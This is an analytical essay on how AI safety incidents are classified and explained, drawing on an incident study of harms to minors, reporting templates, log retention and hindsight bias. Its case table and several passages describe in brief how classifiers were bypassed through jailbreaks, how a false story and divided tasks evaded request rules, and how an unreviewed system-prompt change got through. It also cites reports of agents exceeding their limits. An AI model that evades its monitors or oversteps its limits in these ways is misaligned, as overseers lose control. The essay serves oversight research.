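Some researchers look for patterns across hundreds of incidents instead of examining one closely. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest such study to bear on these questions, covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor and the rest from two other public databases. Two people coded most of the incidents independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Each incident received one primary *failure mode*, the failure most directly involved in the harm.

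| Group of failure modes | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and deployment failures | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse and abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour and technical failures | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that harm to children occurs alongside misuse or failures of deployment and governance more often than alongside defects in the model. That seems plausible, but the size of the difference depends partly on how they grouped the incidents. The first group includes 146 incidents of "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to treat it as a close companion. Someone designed the chatbot to behave that way, so these incidents could also be classed as technical. Moving them would raise the technical group from 15 to 26 per cent and lower the first from 59 to 48 per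 cent.

Snap's chatbot, My AI, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this mainly as a violation of what people expect in that setting, rather than as a defect in the model. An engineer could reasonably call it a design fault, because software could have used the age on the account to restrict the answers.

The rule of choosing the most direct failure is especially unhelpful for misuse. In Almendralejo, Spain, school pupils used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues coded this as malicious use, and noted separately that the app did not restrict images of identifiable children. Malicious use was the primary failure in 228 incidents. In each of them, the code identifies the person who caused the harm, but not which safeguard should have stopped them or whether that safeguard was hard or soft.

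Unused procedures rarely show up in this data. The most likely category for them is "inadequate oversight". The other three categories in its group account for 771 incidents, which leaves at most eight of the 1,331 in which inadequate oversight could be the primary failure. Some unused procedures may also be among the 227 cases of "governance or regulatory noncompliance". But news reports seldom cover whether a company had a procedure, let alone whether anyone carried it out, so the low figure is poor evidence that neglect is rare.

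The coders also found causes harder to agree on than harms. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on 150 incidents with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. If the failure modes were about as common in the sample as in the whole collection, the coders initially disagreed about the cause of roughly a quarter of the incidents. Researchers conventionally want an alpha of at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failure modes provisional.

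HSE's results differ greatly from those of Jiao and colleagues, but comparing them directly is misleading because the two analyses used different coding rules. HSE assigned causes to stages in a system's life, which leads an analyst back to the original specification. Jiao and colleagues chose the failure closest to the harm. In the case of the unread flag, an analyst using HSE's rule might blame the design of the queue, while one using Jiao and colleagues' rule would blame the reviewer.

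### Gaps in definitions and reporting

Analysts need to agree on what an incident is before they can count causes. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in use and find that some require actual harm, while others include events that nearly caused it. Neither OpenAI's failed GPT-5.5 test nor the Amazon researchers' method of bypassing Fable 5's classifier is known to have hurt anyone, so a database limited to actual harm would omit two of the better-documented technical problems. Sidhu and colleagues also note that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which other high-risk industries record routinely.

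Analysts also have no agreed way to count repeated failures. Suppose one jailbreak works in 990 conversations, and reviewers leave ten flags unopened in a neglected queue. Engineering faults account for 99 per cent of incidents if each conversation and each flag counts as one, but half if the jailbreak and the neglected queue each count once.

Many schemes for classifying incidents were not designed to separate engineering faults from unused procedures. A widely used causal scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and when it happened. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme records technical causes. Analysts mark each of its labels as "known" or "potential", so readers can distinguish an established cause from a guess.

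Official report forms also differ. The European Commission's template has fields for what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive causes to a final report. The OECD's version lists categories such as human error, intentional misuse and overreliance, and has a field for whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The EU's AI Act sets a deadline of two to 15 days for reporting a serious incident, depending on the harm. An early report helps warn others, but a company may need more time to find out why its staff did not act.

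*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) found similar gaps in 22 reports about agents that exceeded their limits. Five of the reports did not record whether the agent tried to stop. Older industries have not solved the problem either. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) notes that international regulators still want more rigorous analysis of underlying causes.

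### Records that disappear

An investigator can use technical logs to see what a classifier did, but needs other records to identify an unused procedure. Examples from Sidhu and colleagues include documented safeguards, registers of the risks a company assumed, and the routes for approving or escalating a decision.

Companies also delete conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policy. OpenAI and Anthropic also let some approved customers use their models with no inputs or outputs stored.

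Rules that keep flagged conversations longer than unflagged ones can bias the evidence. Suppose two users plan attacks in January and carry them out in June. A classifier flagged the first user, so the company still has his conversations. It didn't flag the second, and the company deleted his conversations in February. Investigators can establish that nobody acted on the warning about the first user, but they may never learn that the classifier missed the second. Incident studies could then overstate how often people ignore warnings compared with how often software fails to give them.

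Keeping every conversation for years would reduce this bias, but it would also greatly reduce the privacy of millions of people who did nothing wrong. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage only where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent handles money or views material about weapons. This helps only if the company recognises those situations in advance.

Automated monitoring also misses ordinary technical incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. These were production incidents, not necessarily misuse, so the percentage does not measure how often monitoring misses harmful conversations.

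### Hindsight and the first human error

Anyone investigating an attack already knows that the attacker was dangerous. Booth (2012), in *Warp factor*, quotes Reason's observation that people see past events as more foreseeable and avoidable than they were. Booth argues that investigators are mistaken if they believe they have removed this bias from their judgement.

In the earlier example of rare violence, one borderline case in 1,000 ends in an attack. Before the attack, a reviewer has to pick that case out of all 1,000 conversations. An investigator afterward already knows which conversation it was and reads it for warning signs, which will probably be easy to find but may also appear in the other 999.

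Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by mixing the attacker's conversation with 99 others that reviewers closed in the same month and giving all 100 to experienced reviewers who do not know the outcome. If most of them pick out the attacker's conversation and few of the others, the original reviewer probably missed something visible. If they also escalate 40 harmless conversations, the case was less clear than it looks in hindsight. The test won't work if the reviewers recognise the case from the news, and they have more time and fewer distractions than the original reviewer had, but the result would still be better evidence than one investigator's impression.

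Hindsight affects judgements about organisations too. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the dangers before disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. But large organisations receive many warnings, and most are not followed by a disaster. To show that managers should have acted on a particular warning, an investigator needs to compare it with the warnings they ignored without consequence.

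Another common error is to end the analysis once someone's mistake has been found. Dekker describes how engineers, designers and authorities may respond to an accident by insisting that the system was basically safe and had suitable warnings that people failed to look at. An AI company whose reviewers had stopped reading flags could similarly point out, correctly, that its classifier had worked, but this would not explain why the reviewers stopped.

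An investigation can also stop too early at a technical fault. If a jailbreak gets past a classifier, engineers can retrain the classifier within days and report the problem solved. They may never check whether the account had already raised ten flags that no one acted on. This mistake is easy to make with AI systems because testers can demonstrate a jailbreak on demand, while a neglected flag leaves nothing for an outsider to reproduce.

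### Interested parties

Most people who explain an incident have something to gain from a particular explanation. A company facing a lawsuit usually does itself less damage by saying that a difficult judgement turned out badly than by saying that staff ignored an instruction. Blaming one employee may suit the company even better. Plaintiffs benefit from evidence that the company knew of the danger and chose not to act, so they have reason to emphasise the warnings it received and the staff it overruled.

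Regulators may prefer explanations that justify their own powers or leave out their part in events. Officials and people close to Anthropic disagreed about whether the government had approved Fable 5 before its release. Evaluators gain recognition for finding serious weaknesses, but they may also need a company's goodwill to test its next model. Among academic researchers, a specialist in organisational safety is more likely to find an organisational cause than someone who studies classifiers.

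An explanation can be true even if it serves the speaker's interests, but it makes sense to give more weight to statements that harm the speaker's own case. Anthropic's researchers had little to gain by disclosing that an implementation error let text through after their prototype classifier had flagged it, so the disclosure is fairly credible. xAI's account is harder to weigh because admitting that somebody bypassed a review is embarrassing but also places most of the blame on an unnamed person.

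Agreement between opponents is also useful evidence. Both sides accept that humans reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account, so that claim is much safer to rely on than either side's explanation of what happened next.

### The argument that every unused procedure is a design fault

Some readers of safety research will object that "unused procedure" is only a polite term for blaming staff. Their argument runs as follows:

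1. People skip procedures because of conditions at work, such as too many cases, confusing instructions or no reward for taking care.
2. The organisation created those conditions or could have changed them.
3. If a failure results from conditions that an organisation created or could have changed, the organisation designed the work badly.
4. Every unused procedure is therefore a design fault.

Good evidence supports the first premise as a description of most cases. In *The Human Contribution*, Reason explains that awkward procedures promote routine violations, as does a workplace that rarely punishes violations or rewards compliance. He compares these violations to the muddy tracks people make in a city park when they cut across the grass instead of following the architect's path. If everybody violates a procedure, it makes more sense to change the procedure than to lecture each person.

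But working conditions do not explain every omission. If ten reviewers have the same workload and instructions, and nine open every flag assigned to them, the tenth reviewer's unopened flags need another explanation. She may be ill, badly trained or careless. The organisation could have noticed this and helped or replaced her, but that makes the second premise true only if the organisation is responsible for anything it could conceivably have prevented.

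Analysts can measure a lack of capacity separately from neglect. Suppose 1,000 flags arrive each day and the team can properly read 600. Then 400 will go unread however hard the team works, and the company needs fewer flags or more people. If 700 go unread, the shortage explains 400 of them, and the team had time to read the other 300 but didn't.

The third premise creates a bigger problem. If a bad working environment makes every neglected procedure a design fault, the same reasoning could make almost every design fault a neglected procedure. Nearly all engineering faults reached the public because somebody did not run a test, question an assumption or review a change. Both terms would then apply to almost every failure and would not help anyone decide what to repair.

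An analysis is more useful when it separates what failed from why it failed. An investigator can first ask whether following the existing procedure as written would have stopped the harm. If it would have, and the step was available to staff, the procedure was unused. The investigator can then ask why staff didn't use it, and the reason may well be a badly designed queue. If following the procedure would not have helped, the fault lies elsewhere.

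Redesigning the work will often be the best repair, but calling a failure a design fault can hide a decision. If a manager knew that nobody was reading the flags and changed nothing for six months, the label would make it sound as though nobody had a choice.

### The cases compared

For the main cases, the table compares the explanations people have given with the most plausible alternatives. Several of the claims are still disputed.

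| Case | Safeguard | Hard or soft | Cause claimed, and by whom | Rival reading | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Output classifier | Hard | It scored answers without the questions (Anthropic's researchers) | Weak component, since the replacement also used a larger model | Classifier that scores the whole exchange |
| GPT-5.5 test | Refusal training and two-stage monitor | Hard | Configuration issue in the version given to testers (OpenAI) | Issue in the public version (The Decoder) | Further changes, which the institute could not verify |
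| Fable 5 | Hacking classifier | Hard | Serious jailbreak that Anthropic would not fix (US officials) | Minor bypass (Anthropic) or no bypass (Moussouris) | Temporary suspension, then a new classifier |
| GTG-1002 | Rules for single requests, account monitoring | Mostly hard | False story and divided tasks (Anthropic) | Hazard drawn too narrowly, or monitoring too slow | Accounts banned, targets notified |
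| Tumbler Ridge, police decision | Human review and referral | Soft | Account did not meet the test for referral (OpenAI) | Executives overruled the safety team (plaintiffs) | Looser test, direct police contacts |
| Tumbler Ridge, second account | Detection of returning users | Both | Company did not know of the account (OpenAI) | Flag that nobody acted on | Promise of better detection |
| Raine | Moderation software and any follow-up | Hard, perhaps with a soft step | Flags led to no action (parents) | Staff had instructions to read flags and did not; OpenAI denies responsibility | Parental controls introduced later |
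| Grok's system prompt | Review of prompt changes | Soft | Somebody bypassed the review (xAI) | Access controls allowed an unreviewed change | Promise to prevent changes without review |

A remedy is weak evidence of what caused the failure, since a company may choose it because it is quick, a regulator wants it or it will reassure customers. xAI blamed a person but promised new controls. Anthropic built a new classifier after a finding that it considered minor, while the government was keeping Anthropic's model off the market.

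Grok is the only case in the table where the company itself described an unused procedure. The table can't show how common such failures are, or whether most misuse gets through because of faulty software. Outsiders can test a classifier by sending it requests, as the Amazon researchers did, but they can learn about a flag that nobody opened only if the company discloses it, a court orders the records released or an employee talks.
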